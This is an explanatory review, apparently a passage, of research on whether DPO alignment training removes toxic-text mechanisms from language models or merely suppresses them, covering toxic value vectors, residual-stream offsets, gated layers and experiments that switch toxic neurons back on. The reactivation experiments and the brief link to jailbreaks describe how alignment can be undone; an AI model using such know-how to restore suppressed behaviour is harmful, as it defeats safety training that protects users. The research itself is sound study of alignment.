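# Does alignment training remove learned toxicity from a language model or bypass it? Evidence from the model's parameters

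## How a language model comes to produce toxic text, and what removing that ability would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns insults and slurs along with grammar and facts. Developers then usually train it further to behave as people want. This second phase, called alignment training, makes toxic output rarer.

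Researchers disagree about whether alignment training erases whatever in the model produced toxic text or leaves it in place and keeps it from activating. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, argued for the second answer after finding that training barely changed the weights that promote toxic words. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use.) The distinction matters for safety because an ability that is still in the weights may be easy to restore.

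### Where the toxicity comes from

A language model can learn to produce toxic text even when only a small share of its training data is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity scorer over the web text used to train GPT-2. It rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, and 2.1% in an open replica of the collection. They then had five language models generate text without a prompt, and all five produced a toxic passage within 100 attempts. When GPT-2 continued a non-toxic half-sentence 25 times, the chance of at least one toxic result was still 48%, compared with 88% for a toxic half-sentence.

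The same study tried to remove the toxicity by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on only non-toxic documents. The chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts fell from 33% to 9% for unprompted writing, but only from 88% to 59% after toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining data. Their measurements could not answer this because the scorer evaluated only the generated text. A model that has lost an ability and a model that rarely uses it can produce the same text on a given set of prompts. Telling them apart requires examining the weights and internal activity.

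### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT2-medium, the model that most of the early work on this question examined). This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, in two steps:

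$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Att}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention step, Att, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, also called the feed-forward layer, works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the finished vector with each vocabulary token's embedding, a stored vector for that token. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The higher a token's dot product, the more probable the model makes that token.

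MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and most of the work on toxicity looks there. An MLP layer consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT2-medium, and each neuron *i* has two vectors of its own. The key vector *k* decides how strongly the neuron fires. The value vector *v* is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it does. The layer's whole output is a weighted sum of value vectors (leaving out some constant terms):

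$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

The number *m* is the neuron's activation, and σ is a fixed function that lets positive inputs through and shrinks negative ones toward zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which turns an input of 2 into about 1.95 and an input of −1 into about −0.16. So a neuron that is "off" in GPT-2 seldom has an activation of exactly zero. It adds a small multiple of its value vector with the sign reversed, which matters when thousands of neurons do it at once.

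The names "key" and "value" come from an analogy with a lookup memory, in which a query matches some keys and retrieves what is stored under them. To test how far the analogy holds, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took 160 random keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found the 25 training passages that activated each key most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to passages about television shows, and another to passages ending in a range of times. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features such as a shared last word, while the upper layers had more keys for topics.

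The study also gives a reason for caution about single neurons, which is that a layer's output combines many of them. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the word that the layer as a whole favoured most was not the top word of any of its individual value vectors.

### Reading a value vector as a list of words

A value vector has the same length as a token's embedding, so one can compare the two directly. Take the dot product of a value vector with every embedding in the vocabulary, sort the tokens by the result, and the top of the list shows which words the neuron promotes. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out why this is informative. If a neuron with activation *m* adds its value vector to the residual stream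 *x*, the probability of a token with embedding *e* changes as follows, before the model rescales all probabilities to sum to one:

$$p(\text{token}) \propto \exp(e \cdot x)\,\exp(m\, e \cdot v)$$

In the second factor, the dot product *e · v* depends only on the weights and is the same for every input, while the activation *m* depends on the text the model is reading. Suppose that *e · v* is 0.5 for some swear word. With an activation of 1.95, the neuron multiplies the word's unscaled probability by about 2.7; with an activation of −0.16, it multiplies it by about 0.92. Much of the later argument about alignment training relies on this distinction, because training can make a word rarer by changing the value vector or by changing how often and how strongly the neuron fires.

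Some of the resulting lists are easy to interpret. One value vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. In GPT2-medium, Lee and colleagues found one in layer 19 whose list is mostly obscenities and includes "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 that promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Many other lists are much harder to interpret. When annotators looked for concepts in the top 30 tokens of sampled value vectors, they could assign about 37% of the tokens to a concept in GPT-2, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The method therefore finds real structure but leaves much unexplained, and it ignores any effect a neuron has on the output by changing what later layers do.

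Interpretability researchers have since built other tools, notably sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler features. The older key-value reading has held up well in a recent comparison, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Gated layers

The formula for *m* above fits GPT-2 but not most newer models. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the MLP layer with a gated version, in which each neuron has two input vectors, *k* and *w*, and its activation is a product:

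$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

The first factor is the gate. When it is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the second factor is. Gated layers predicted held-out text slightly better than ungated ones of the same size. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, but developers adopted the design anyway. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one variant, SwiGLU, as the most widely used in recent models.

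The output is still a sum of value vectors, so the word lists work as before. But training now has two ways to quiet a toxic neuron, through the gate or through the second factor. The second factor can also be strongly negative while the gate is open, in which case the neuron subtracts its value vector from the residual stream in earnest, where an ungated GELU neuron could manage only a trickle. A mechanism that researchers find in GPT-2 may therefore take a different form in Llama. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, compared four models that differ in this respect and in size:

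| Model | Layers | Numbers in the residual stream | Neurons per layer | Function σ | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | GELU | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | SiLU | yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 9,216 | GELU (tanh form) | yes |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | SiLU | yes |

GPT2-medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752. Reading the word list for every neuron by hand is impractical, so researchers need a way to pick out the toxic neurons.

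### The toxicity probe

The usual tool is a toxicity probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. Researchers feed the model comments that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic, record the residual stream at the last layer, and average it over all the tokens of the comment. They then fit a single vector *W* and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \text{logistic}(W \cdot \bar{x} + b)$$

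where x̄ is the averaged state and the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change. The labelled comments come from the Jigsaw toxic comment dataset, which has 561,808 of them; both Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained on 90% and tested on the rest. The first group's probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly in GPT2-medium. The second group's probes scored between 91% and 96% across the four models in the table.

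The probe's vector *W* gives a toxic direction in the residual stream. The further a state lies along it, the more toxic the probe rates the text. Researchers use *W* in three ways. First, they search the MLP layers for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction, measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for opposite ones). They call these toxic vectors, and the corresponding neurons toxic neurons. Second, they subtract a multiple of *W* from the residual stream while the model generates text, to see whether toxicity falls. Third, they measure how much each neuron pushes the stream along *W* before and after alignment training.

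One can also read *W* as a list of words. For GPT2-medium and Mistral-7B the list is almost entirely obscenities, but for Llama-3.1-8B it also includes fragments such as "kommen" and "iyah", so the direction is less clean in that model. A probe also shows only that toxicity can be read from the model's state, not that the model uses that direction when it generates text.

### Prompts and scorers

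Most of these studies measure toxic output with prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model writes the rest. The prompts that drew highly toxic text from all five models they tested form the "challenge" subset, which has 1,225 prompts in the original paper and 1,199 in the later studies. Some of these prompts are toxic themselves, and others lead up to a common vulgar phrase, for instance by breaking off after "full of". The subset is a stress test, so scores on it are weak evidence of how often a model is toxic in ordinary use.

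Both the original study and that of Lee and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would find a text toxic, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. When Gehman and colleagues judged samples of text themselves, they agreed with it on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output. It relies heavily on swear words and overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or is in African American English. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements with it.

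Yang and colleagues instead used Detoxify, an openly available classifier built by fine-tuning the language model BERT to recognise toxic text. On the challenge prompts, untreated GPT2-medium scores 0.453 in the study that used Perspective and 0.545 in the one that used Detoxify. Because the two scales don't match, it is safer to compare scores within a study than across studies.

A model that writes gibberish would also score well on toxicity, so the studies check that the model still handles ordinary language. The main check is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a standard text, here Wikipedia articles from the Wikitext-2 dataset. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some papers report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, so GPT2-medium's perplexity of 21.7 in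 one study and its log perplexity of 3.08 in the other are the same result. Both studies also report an F1 score, which measures how many words the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the real continuations.

### Direct preference optimization

The alignment method in most of this work is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It learns from pairs of texts. For a prompt *c* there is a preferred continuation *y⁺* and a rejected one *y⁻*; in the toxicity experiments *c* is a sentence from Wikipedia, *y⁺* is harmless and *y⁻* is toxic. Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 such pairs, and Yang and colleagues reused them. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the pairs:

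$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{logistic}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c)}\right)$$

Here π_θ(*y* | *c*) is the probability that the model in training gives to continuation *y* after prompt *c*, and π_ref is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a text. The loss falls when the fraction for the preferred text rises relative to the fraction for the rejected, toxic one. It can therefore fall even while both texts become less likely, provided the toxic one drops further.

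At the first step the two models are identical, both fractions are 1, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each pair then pulls on the weights in proportion to how wrong the model still is about it. The pull starts at half its maximum and fades as the model learns to separate the two texts, at a rate that depends on β. With β at 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the odds between the two continuations must shift by a factor of about 22,000 before the pull drops from 0.50 to 0.27. Spread over 20 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.6 per token.

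The formula includes the reference model because of how it was derived. Rafailov and colleagues began with an older goal, which was to find the model that maximizes reward from human judges minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution multiplies the original model's probability for each text by exp(reward/β), then rescales. Solving for the reward gives an expression in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two continuations of the same prompt, leaving the DPO loss. This loss requires no separate reward model, and its fractions still contain the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of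 the reference model.

A larger β holds the model closer to the original. But the penalty applies to the probabilities of texts, and the loss has no term for weights or activations. If deleting a toxic vector and leaving it idle produce the same output probabilities, the loss is the same for both. Training may therefore make only a small adjustment, but the loss does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested empirically.

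### Toxic language, dangerous instructions and refusal

Studies of "harmful" output do not all examine the same behaviour. Perspective defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. That covers insults, slurs, obscenity and threats, and the experiments on GPT2-medium measured this kind of toxicity. Dangerous instructions can be harmful without being rude, so a toxicity scorer could rate a clear, courteous explanation of how to make a poison as harmless. Such an explanation also depends on knowledge of chemistry that has legitimate uses, whereas a single value vector can make a swear word more likely.

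Refusal is a separate behaviour, in which a chat model declines a request. A base model such as GPT2-medium only continues text, so it has no refusal behaviour to study. A chat model that stops refusing may start giving dangerous instructions, but this is evidence about the mechanism that recognises and turns down requests, not about how the model stores the instructions. So we cannot conclude from the survival of toxic vectors after DPO alone that knowledge of poisons survives safety training, nor can we find out where toxic language comes from by switching off refusal.

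### What bypass and removal predict

Bypass means the model produces less toxic text but still contains the components that can produce it. Removal means those components, or the information in them, are gone, so restoring the behaviour is no easier than training a model to learn it from scratch.

An experiment from before DPO gives a clear case of bypass. Geva and colleagues chose ten value vectors in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while the model wrote. The share of toxic continuations on the challenge prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. No weight changed, and the toxicity would return as soon as anyone released the ten neurons. Their 2022 paper said as much: the method "only changes the intensity in which this information is exposed". With DPO the matter is harder to judge, because training does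 alter the weights. The two accounts lead to different expectations in four places:

| What researchers observe | If training bypasses toxicity | If training removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Toxic vectors remain and promote the same words | Toxic vectors are gone or promote other words, and no other component has taken over their role |
| Activations | Toxic neurons fire less, or other neurons cancel their effect | No pattern of activity the model can reach produces toxic text |
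| Interventions | Switching the old components back on restores toxic output | Switching them back on does nothing of the kind |
| Relearning | A little further training brings the behaviour back | The behaviour takes as much training as it would in a model that never had it |

The evidence in the table varies in strength. Unchanged toxic vectors are evidence against removal, but changed vectors do not prove removal, because the same information may be stored elsewhere in the network. Lower activations are consistent with bypass, but they would also occur while the ability was being removed. An intervention that restores toxic text is stronger evidence of bypass, because it shows that the remaining parts still work. An intervention that fails to restore it does not prove removal, because it may only have targeted the wrong neurons.

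Relearning is the most direct test of whether toxicity has been removed, but it needs a baseline. Any capable model can learn to insult people from enough examples, so the return of toxicity after such training is only weak evidence that the ability was still there. The fair comparison is with a similar model that never saw toxic text in pretraining. Researchers can train both models on the same toxic examples and count how many each needs to reach the same toxicity score.

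## The case that alignment leaves toxic weights in place and avoids them

The claim that DPO bypasses toxicity dates from January 2024, when Lee and colleagues released a study of GPT2-medium. The version they presented at ICML that July added Llama2-7B, a model about 20 times larger with gated MLP layers. In both models, DPO made toxic text rarer but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites this result as a sign that alignment may reduce toxic behaviour "without fully removing the underlying toxic capability".

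### Finding the vectors that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors by their cosine similarity to the toxicity probe's vector *W* and kept the top 128 as toxic vectors. Other cut-offs gave similar results. The seven toxic vectors they list for GPT2-medium are in layers 12 to 19 (counting from zero), in the second half of the network. These vectors promote different kinds of abusive language. One promotes "idiots" and "whining", another "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and another sexual terms.

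Many of these vectors overlap, so the team also applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions a set of vectors shares. The first direction promotes insults and obscenities. The next two promote sexual words, and one of them is mostly about women, which the team attributes to the dataset and the model.

A word list shows which tokens a vector would promote, but not whether the vector matters when the model writes. To test that, they subtracted a multiple of a vector *u* from the residual stream at the last layer while the model generated text:

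$$x_{\text{last}} \leftarrow x_{\text{last}} - \alpha u$$

They tried the probe's vector, the main shared direction, and a single toxic vector from layer 19. For each, they chose the multiplier α so that perplexity rose about as much as it did after DPO. The methods can therefore be compared at a similar level of harm to ordinary language modeling.

| | GPT2-medium: toxicity | Perplexity | F1 | Llama2-7B: toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
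|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.193 | 0.359 | 6.10 | 0.227 |
| Subtract the probe's vector | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 | 0.256 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Subtract one toxic vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Subtract the main shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 6.50 | 0.225 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 | 0.138 | 6.59 | 0.194 |

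In GPT2-medium, subtracting a single value vector cut toxicity by a third. In Llama2, it cut toxicity by about half, more than subtracting the probe's own vector did. So these vectors do promote toxic text. But subtracting a vector at the last layer changes token scores almost directly. It lowers the score of a token with embedding *e* by about α(*e · u*), whatever the text and whether or not the neuron fired. The test therefore doesn't measure how much of the unmodified model's toxicity came from that neuron.

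### What changed after DPO, and what did not

GPT-2 generated both continuations in each training pair, starting from a Wikipedia sentence. For the preferred continuation, it always picked the most probable next token. For the toxic one, Lee and colleagues used PPLM, which adjusts a model's internal activity during generation so that a classifier rates the text higher for some attribute. Their classifier was the toxicity probe, so the same vector *W* determined which neurons counted as toxic and shaped the toxic examples. Training may therefore have acted on those neurons more than it would have with human-written insults, although the final toxicity scores did not depend on the probe.

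The team stopped training once the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,700 of the 24,576 pairs. By then, GPT2-medium's toxicity score had fallen by 54% and its perplexity had risen by about 8%. The trained model continued "Holy" with "cow", where the original model had used an obscenity, and it continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". In all three published examples, the obscenity was still among the trained model's five most probable next words.

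To see where in the network the difference arose, they took 295 prompts that had led GPT-2 to produce one particular swear word. They then applied the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into word probabilities after each step as though that step were the last. In the original model, the steps that raised the word's probability most were all MLP steps. After DPO, the word's probability rose far less across these steps.

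They then compared the weights before and after alignment training. In both models, every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001. In GPT-2, the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores changed more, but still by less than 0.001. The key and value vectors of the toxic neurons also barely changed, so the toxic vectors promoted the same words as before. This is what we would expect of the weights if training bypassed toxicity rather than removing it. But two models with similar weights can still work differently, and the trained models wrote different text from the originals, so the explanation had to lie in the activations.

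### The offset in GPT2-medium

Lee and colleagues had GPT2-medium generate 20 tokens for each challenge prompt before and after DPO, and the leading toxic neurons had lower average activations afterward. The neurons' key vectors had hardly changed, so the team looked for a change in their input, the residual stream.

They describe this in terms of regions. The toxic region of a neuron, in their sense, is the set of all residual-stream vectors that make the neuron fire:

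$$\gamma(k) = \{\,x : \sigma(k \cdot x) > 0\,\}$$

With GELU, σ is positive exactly when its input is positive, so the region consists of every *x* for which *k · x* > 0. This is a half-space whose flat boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to the key. DPO could therefore stop the neuron from firing without changing its weights, by moving the residual stream across the boundary.

The team measured the movement by subtracting the original model's residual stream from the trained model's on the same prompts, just before the MLP step of a layer. They call this difference the offset. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, the streams for different prompts had shifted consistently in one direction, and fewer of them activated the toxic neuron. Layers 12, 13 and 18 looked similar.

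An offset this consistent can come from many tiny changes. Take a toxic neuron whose key has a dot product of 0.4 with the residual stream, so that its activation is about 0.26. Suppose that 1,000 neurons in earlier layers each have an activation of −0.05 on this text, and that training moves each of their value vectors by +0.01 along the toxic neuron's key. (To keep the numbers simple, let the key have length 1.) Together they change the key's dot product with the stream by

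$$1{,}000 \times (-0.05) \times 0.01 = -0.5$$

The dot product falls from 0.4 to −0.1, and the activation from 0.26 to about −0.05. The toxic neuron has left its firing region and now makes its words slightly less likely, though its key and value vectors are unchanged. No single neuron contributed more than 0.0005 to the change. GPT2-medium has 77,824 neurons before layer 19, so if all of them took part, a movement of about 0.00013 each would be enough.

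The value vectors in this example move towards the toxic key, yet the stream moves away from it. Lee and colleagues unexpectedly found the same thing in the real model, where most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had shifted in the direction opposite to the offset. They attribute this to the small negative activations of inactive GELU neurons, which reverse each value vector, so that a change against the offset adds to it. Yang and colleagues later found that 87% of the MLP neurons in this model, GPT2-medium, have negative activations on average.

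The reversal is less mysterious if we work out what gradient descent does to a value vector. Suppose that the loss would fall if the residual stream moved in a direction *d*. A value vector affects the stream only after multiplication by its activation *m*, so its gradient contains the same factor. A training step with step size η then produces these changes:

$$\Delta v_i = \eta\, m_i\, d, \qquad m_i\, \Delta v_i = \eta\, m_i^2\, d$$

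When *m* is negative, the value vector moves against *d*, but its contribution to the residual stream still moves along *d* because the change in that contribution is proportional to *m*². The same training step would move an active neuron's value vector in the direction of the offset. The opposite shifts therefore follow from ordinary training in a network where most neurons have slightly negative activations, and they require no special mechanism for avoiding toxicity.

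These measurements establish an offset and show that the changes in the value vectors could have helped produce it. The team compared directions but did not add up the contributions, so the measurements don't show how much of the offset came from those changes. Changes in the attention steps or in the earlier neurons' activations may have produced part of it.

The idea of leaving a toxic region also probably does not describe what happened to most toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations of the 100 neurons in GPT2-medium whose value vectors best match the probe, and most averages were weakly negative both before and after DPO. This does not refute the account, because a neuron with a negative average can still fire strongly on a few tokens. But the typical toxic neuron was already barely active on the typical token before DPO, and the team also found that toxic neurons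 explain only a small part of DPO's effect.

### Closed gates in Llama2

DPO had a similar effect on Llama2, but through a different mechanism. In the three leading toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues plotted, the gate and the second factor were both smaller after DPO. The neuron's activation is the product of the two, so halving both would cut it to a quarter. The value vectors again stayed as they were, so the team describes the toxic vectors as "turned off".

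They did not find the pattern from GPT2-medium, in which earlier value vectors shift against the offset. Llama2 may still have an offset, though. By the derivation above, the one-sided pattern appears only when most neurons have negative activations. Yang and colleagues found that about half the neurons are negative in each of three newer gated models, including Llama-3.1-8B. If Llama2 is similar, about half of its value vectors would shift with an offset and half against it, and a plot like the one for GPT2-medium would show no clear direction. Something must also have closed the gates. A gate depends only on its own weights and the residual stream, so either the stream changed or very small changes in the gate's weights were enough. The team did not determine which.

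The Llama2 results also fit less well with the idea that DPO preserves everything except toxicity. After DPO, Llama2's F1 score fell about 15%, from 0.227 to 0.194, while GPT2-medium's rose slightly. Subtracting one toxic vector from Llama2 instead left its score at 0.225. DPO evidently changed how Llama2 continues ordinary Wikipedia sentences, even though all its parameters kept a similarity above 0.99 to their original values.

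Later papers tend to omit this difference between the models when they summarise the finding. For instance, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* attributes "distributed offsets" to DPO in general, although the evidence for the offset comes from GPT2-medium alone.

### Switching toxic neurons back on

If the toxic vectors are intact but inactive, activating them more strongly should make the model produce toxic text again. Lee and colleagues tested this by intervening on a few toxic neurons in the trained models, without further training. This is a causal test, unlike the comparisons of weights and activations.

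In GPT2-medium, the intervention raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453. Perplexity and F1 barely changed. Since perplexity did not return to the original model's slightly better level, the intervention had not simply undone the training.

Llama2 recovered much less. DPO had lowered its score from 0.359 to 0.138. Acting on the gates of toxic neurons raised it to 0.217, undoing 36% of the drop, and acting on the second factor raised it to 0.244, undoing 48%. Lee and colleagues describe both models as reverting to their toxic behaviour, but for Llama2 that overstates the result. The rest of the drop may involve toxic neurons that the test left alone or changes elsewhere in the network, and the test cannot distinguish between these.

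Even the full recovery in GPT2-medium shows only that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when activated strongly enough. It doesn't show that DPO had reduced toxicity by quieting those neurons, since activating them strongly could outweigh a reduction that came from elsewhere in the model. It would have helped to run the same intervention on the original model, to see whether its toxicity would rise well above 0.453, and to intervene on randomly chosen neurons.

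*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) amplified the positive activations of toxic vectors in Qwen3, and toxicity rose rapidly. Amplifying the vectors least aligned with the toxic direction lowered it. This contrast makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would produce toxic text. The first result also shows that amplifying the activations of toxic neurons can raise toxicity without first undoing an offset.

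### Does the test enlarge the toxic region?

Lee and colleagues explain the recovery in GPT2-medium by saying that their intervention, which lengthens key vectors, enlarges the toxic regions so that the residual stream passes through them again. This does not follow from their own definition of a region. For any positive number *c*,

$$(c\,k) \cdot x > 0 \iff k \cdot x > 0$$

Multiplying a key by a positive number leaves the boundary where it was, and any residual stream that was outside the region stays outside.

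Lengthening a key changes how strongly the neuron responds. Doubling it turns a dot product of 0.3 into 0.6 and raises the activation from 0.19 to 0.44. A dot product of −0.1 becomes −0.2, and the activation falls from −0.05 to −0.08, which makes toxic words a little less likely. By the paper's formula, then, lengthening a key can raise toxicity only through tokens for which the neuron's activation was still positive after DPO.

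The formula leaves out a detail of the real network. In GPT-2, the neuron adds a constant called a bias to the dot product before applying GELU. Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)*, a software company's guide to building GPT-2, lists bias terms for both halves of the layer. With a bias *b*, a neuron with a lengthened key fires when

$$c\,(k \cdot x) + b > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k \cdot x > -\frac{b}{c}$$

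With a bias, lengthening the key can move the boundary. If the bias is −0.3, the original neuron fires only when *k · x* exceeds 0.3. Doubling the key's length while keeping the bias the same lowers the threshold on the original *k · x* to 0.15, so a stream with a dot product of 0.2 now falls inside the region where the neuron fires. With a positive bias, lengthening the key shrinks that region instead.

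So the paper's explanation could be right for toxic neurons with negative biases, which anyone could check because GPT-2's weights are public. Without that check, the test result is consistent with two explanations. In one, DPO moved the stream out of the toxic regions, and the test enlarged those regions until they included it again. In the other, the neurons kept firing on some tokens after DPO, and the test amplified that remaining activity. The toxic vectors still work in both cases, so the test is still evidence against removal. The recovery of toxicity is weaker evidence that the offset moved the stream out of the toxic regions.

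Lee and colleagues also suggest that their result mechanically explains jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an aligned model to misbehave. A jailbreak changes only the text that the model reads, so their account requires that the prompt move the residual stream back to where toxic neurons fire strongly. That is plausible if the neurons are intact, but the researchers tested their account by changing the model and did not use adversarial prompts.

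### Why the changes are so small

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original, made the changes small and spread them over the network. A large change to a few weights might damage what the model learned in pretraining, whereas thousands of tiny changes can reduce toxicity with little effect on anything else. Lee and colleagues did not test this hypothesis by training a model without the penalty. DPO's penalty applies to the probabilities of texts, so it could restrain the weights only indirectly.

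A simpler explanation is that the training was short and used a low learning rate. Training GPT2-medium on about 6,700 pairs in batches of four took roughly 1,700 updates, with a learning rate of 0.000001. The optimiser, RMSprop, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a typical update moves a weight by about the learning rate. Even if every update had moved a weight in the same direction, it could hardly have changed by more than 0.002 in total. For a vector with entries of around 0.02, changing every entry by 0.002 would still leave its cosine similarity to the original at about 0.995. Some of the similarity would therefore have occurred with almost any loss.

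This cannot be the whole explanation, because the result also holds under stronger training. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and up to five passes through the pairs, and the value vectors in all four of their models still had a similarity of 0.99. They also attribute the result to the KL penalty, but they too did not test training without it, and they tuned the KL weight for each model to preserve the model's ordinary language.

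More direct evidence suggests that the KL penalty does not explain why most weights barely change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after training with seven methods, including DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, meaning they had moved by no more than 0.00001. The researchers then trained one model by reinforcement learning with and without both the KL penalty and a limit on the size of updates. With both in place, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 68.8% without them. SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model, left 86.5% unchanged.

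It mattered much more whether the training texts resembled what the model already produced. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in a model that had first trained on similar data, but under 8% in one that had not, although the loss included the reference model in both cases. Mukherjee and colleagues reason that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. This explanation also fits the small changes to GPT-2's weights in the toxicity experiment, where GPT-2 had generated both the harmless and the toxic continuations.

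The comparison is limited because the share of unchanged weights is a different measure from cosine similarity. A model could change every weight slightly and keep a similarity above 0.99. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not study toxicity. Still, their results support the observation that the KL penalty was meant to explain, but make the penalty an unlikely main cause. DPO's changes were spread almost evenly over the layers, except for those that normalise the residual stream, which barely changed.

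### Wrappers in the later layers

Lee and colleagues contrast their distributed offset with an earlier result, in which fine-tuning made a small change in one place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, worked mainly with small transformers and artificial tasks, so that they would know exactly which abilities a model had before fine-tuning. (They first released the paper in November 2023.)

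In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, with almost no practice at counting *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one, and it apparently did, because it failed on strings that broke the pattern. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again and became worse at the new task. Using a linear probe, they could also still recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model's internal states.

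Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. The old ability still runs, and the wrapper changes what happens to its output. They often found the wrapper in the second half of the network. The old ability survived well when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, but fine-tuning at a tenth of that rate could damage it, especially when the new task offered a shortcut like the one above.

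Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty explains the contrast, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and may be free to make large, local changes. The evidence from Mukherjee's group also counts against this. Ordinary fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights in their sample, so the lack of a penalty does not by itself confine changes to one place. The two experiments also differ in almost everything else, including model size, loss and task. A few neurons can add one to a count, whereas a model may need many adjustments to avoid insults in every context. The counting study located a change by deleting neurons, while the toxicity study compared weights. A network could change slightly everywhere and still depend on a few neurons for the new behaviour.

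The two studies agree on the main question, since both found the old ability still in place after training. Unlike the toxicity study, Jain and colleagues also compared their models with one that never had the ability. They pretrained small language models on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Then they trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining.

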